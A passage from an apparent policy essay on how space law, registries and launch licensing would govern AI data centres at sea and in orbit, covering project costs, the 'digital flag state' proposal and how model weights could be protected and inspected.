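Other offshore projects are either less developed or closer to shore. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that the Scottish company Mocean Energy wants to build clusters of up to 100 megawatts, though its trial unit generated about 10 kilowatts. Massachusetts-based DeepGreen has applied to study seabed sites off Maine and Alaska, and the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans a data centre on a ship moored in port. The DeepGreen and Mitsui projects would each have a host state, as a data centre on land does.

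### How a satellite gets its law

Space law ties private companies to states more tightly than the law of the sea does. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of companies. The "appropriate" state must authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", but the term usually covers the state where the operator is based.

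Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is liable for damage the object causes to other states. The 1972 Liability Convention makes these launching states liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault, but for damage in space only if they are at fault. These rules give governments a strong reason to prevent crashes but much less reason to protect model weights, since harm from a cyberattack using a stolen model would hardly count as damage caused by the satellite that held it.

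Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. The 1975 Registration Convention requires a launching state to enter the object in a national register and send the United Nations basic details, including the object's orbit and general function. These details would not reveal how the operator protects a model.

A satellite can have several launching states but only one state of registry. Suppose a company in Norland, the imaginary lenient state, bought a launch from Florida. The United States would be a launching state because the rocket left from its territory. Norland would probably be one too because its company procured the launch, although governments disagree about whether a private purchase is enough. The two states would have to decide together which of them registered the satellite, and it is usually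 the operator's state. They could also make a separate agreement about jurisdiction and control, so an outsider might not be able to tell from the register which state had them.

Changing a satellite's register after launch is harder than changing a ship's, because only a launching state can register a satellite. When Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, several satellites moved from the British register to the Chinese one. China could register them because they had been launched on Chinese rockets. An operator that launched a satellite under a strict registry couldn't move it to Norland's if Norland had played no part in the launch.

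The operator could still sell the satellite to a Norland company, which would then control it from the ground. The satellite's registration would stay the same, but the registry state might struggle to enforce its orders. A 2007 UN resolution recommends, but does not require, that states report such changes of supervision. American export law is stricter and treats transferring the registration, control or ownership of many spacecraft to a foreigner as an export.

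### Projects in orbit and what they might cost

The main attraction of orbit is energy. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel gets almost constant sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes the main projects.

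| Project | Plan | Progress by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to one million data centre satellites | Application filed with the American communications regulator, the FCC |
| Google's Suncatcher | Tight clusters of satellites carrying Google's AI chips | Announced in November 2025; chips tested for radiation on the ground |
| Starcloud | A large station with modules of about 40 megawatts | A 60-kilogram test satellite with one H100, launched in 2025 |
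| Three-Body (China) | A constellation for computing in orbit | 12 satellites operating; ran Alibaba's Qwen3 model |

The number of satellites in SpaceX's application to the FCC is an upper limit, about 50 times the number now in orbit by Forethought's count. Even if the FCC approves the application, SpaceX may never build that many.

Forethought finds that the case for orbit depends mostly on the price of launches, now around $1,500 a kilogram. Space solar power would match the cost of off-grid solar power on Earth at about $250. It compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion of computer hardware in each case:

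| Location | Launch price per kg | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion |
| Orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Getting rid of heat is less of a problem than critics often suppose and takes 2–5% of the total cost. Broken chips are a bigger one, because nobody can replace them. At a failure rate of 9% a year, an orbital data centre would lose about 38% of its chips in five years:

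1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

The estimates already allow for this. But at a launch price of $100 a kilogram, orbital data centres have only about a 7% advantage over those on the grid, and that depends on lighter servers as well as cheaper rockets. A slightly higher failure rate could eliminate the advantage.

The price can fall that far only if SpaceX learns to reuse both stages of Starship, its largest rocket, about ten times each. As of Forethought's report, SpaceX had reused a booster but never the upper stage. American approvals also capped Starship at 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt, and Forethought thinks that number would have to rise at least 35-fold. It expects orbital data centres to supply little of the world's compute before 2030, but possibly much of the new capacity built in the following decade. These forecasts are very uncertain. One scenario has 4 gigawatts launched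 in 2031, and another has up to 100 gigawatts operating by the end of 2030.

Orbital data centres would probably also begin by running models, because links between satellites are too slow for training. Google hopes to overcome this by flying its satellites within about a kilometre of one another, and Starcloud by joining its modules into one structure. Different states could then register different modules of the same structure, as on the International Space Station, where each partner keeps jurisdiction over the parts it registered.

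### The "digital flag state"

Joseph Yaffe's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) proposes that the law of the state that registers a satellite should cover the data on it as well as the hardware. Yaffe is chief operating and legal officer of Aetherflux, which plans its own orbital data centres and would gain from a simple rule.

His example is a bank that sends a fraud detection model to an American satellite, which then passes over a country under sanctions. He says it is unclear whether the bank has exported the model. Under his rule, a US-licensed satellite would count as American soil for privacy and export law wherever it flew. Other states' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data went up or came down. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that its hardware was isolated and that nobody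 had tampered with it.

The problem Yaffe describes is smaller than he suggests. No state has sovereignty in orbit, and American export rules already exclude launching an item into space from the definition of an export. Whether Europe's data protection law applies depends on who handles the data and whose data it is, so a satellite doesn't come under it merely by passing over France. The rule may still be worth writing down because it would reassure cautious banks.

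A rule that data in orbit is "subject only to the flag state of the satellite" would be risky for a security standard if other countries adopted it in full. A developer could register its satellites in Norland, upload its weights and argue that the EU's security duty no longer applied to them because only the model's answers reached Europe. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't require that result. It gives the registry state jurisdiction without expressly ending other states' authority over the owner or the market. Governments could accept that the registry state's law applies and still keep their own claims to jurisdiction.

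Yaffe's condition is the most useful part of the proposal. A regulator could demand the same cryptographic proof without giving the operator immunity in return, and could check it from the ground. The proof would cover only the hardware, so it wouldn't show who held the encryption keys on Earth.

### What the operators can't leave behind

Forethought warns that developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction over compute in space. Anyone who tried would still need a good deal from states.

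| What the operator needs | At sea | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American export law applies to almost all advanced chips | The same |
| A way to get there | A shipyard and a port | A launch, which needs a licence |
| A connection | Usually a satellite service such as Starlink | Licensed radio spectrum, and ground stations on some state's territory |
| A register | A flag, or the risk of boarding | The register of a launching state |
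| Owners and staff | Their home state's law | The same, plus that state's duty to supervise |
| Customers | Market rules such as the EU's security duty | The same |

In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused to license them, fearing that they would be too small to track. Swarm got its satellites into orbit by launching abroad, but it remained under US jurisdiction. The FCC fined it $900,000, and the company still needed the FCC's approval for its later satellites. Losing access to spectrum would worry a frontier developer, though a fine of that size would not.

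States compete for this business. Tonga claimed a string of valuable satellite positions in the late 1980s and leased them to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans with the UN's telecommunications agency for more than 300,000 satellites, a project linked to a foreign entrepreneur's company. A lenient state could offer data centre operators spectrum filings as well as a place on its register. Other countries could still refuse to let the satellites communicate with customers or ground stations on their territory. Lasers could replace radio for the link to Earth and need no spectrum licence, but the receiving station would still be under some country's jurisdiction.

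Launches could become the strongest of these ties. Forethought expects orbital computers to last about five years, so an operator would have to keep buying launches to maintain its capacity. SpaceX is the only company likely to offer cheap enough launches soon, and the American government licenses it. Before each launch, the government could require proof that the customer was protecting its model weights, and the threat to block the launch would be credible as long as there was no other cheap rocket. Its current launch rules deal mainly with safety and national security, and none sets a protection level for weights.

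SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI, so it would police its competitors' access as well as its own. China could give its developers chips, launches, a register and customers without American help, though Forethought doesn't expect China's comparable rocket to fly before 2030.

### Harder to inspect and harder to rob

Inspectors can visit a data centre in Norland if its government agrees, but they cannot visit one in orbit even with its government's consent. The Outer Space Treaty gives states a right to visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not satellites, and space law has no equivalent of a warship's right to board other ships.

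Inspectors would have to examine a satellite before launch, while it was still in the factory. This might be more reliable than inspection on land, where an operator can pass and then replace a lock or connect a forbidden cable the next day. Once a satellite is in orbit, its hardware stays much as the inspector left it. The operator can still change the software, so a regulator would need regular cryptographic proof of what the satellite was running, and access to the control centre and its records.

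The size of an orbital data centre is easier to check from outside. A satellite can't use more power than its panels collect or its radiators shed. By Forethought's figures, 100 square metres of radiator at 20°C can shed about 63 kilowatts of heat, enough for about 45 H100s. A large data centre therefore needs large panels and radiators, so a government with good telescopes could spot an undeclared one, though it couldn't tell whose model it was running.

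The distance that makes an orbital data centre hard to inspect also makes it hard to steal from. It has no staff on board to bribe, no visitors and no USB ports, which removes some of the threats that RAND found hardest to stop. Forethought suggests launching satellites without model weights, sending the weights up over an encrypted link and never letting them come back down. A thief would then have to attack the ground stations, the control centre or the factory. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by breaking into the ground network of the satellite company Viasat.

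Distance from shore helps protect a node at sea from thieves, who need a ship and have to find the node, but it also delays help. An uncrewed node has no guards, and a patrol vessel travelling at 20 knots takes more than two days to cover 1,000 nautical miles. A foreign navy could tow the node away before help arrived, so the operator would have to rely on encryption and on chips that erase their keys when someone opens the container.

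If a model was trained on land, these precautions protect only the copies at sea or in orbit. The developer's original weights are still in a data centre on land, where thieves can reach them more easily and the host state can send inspectors.
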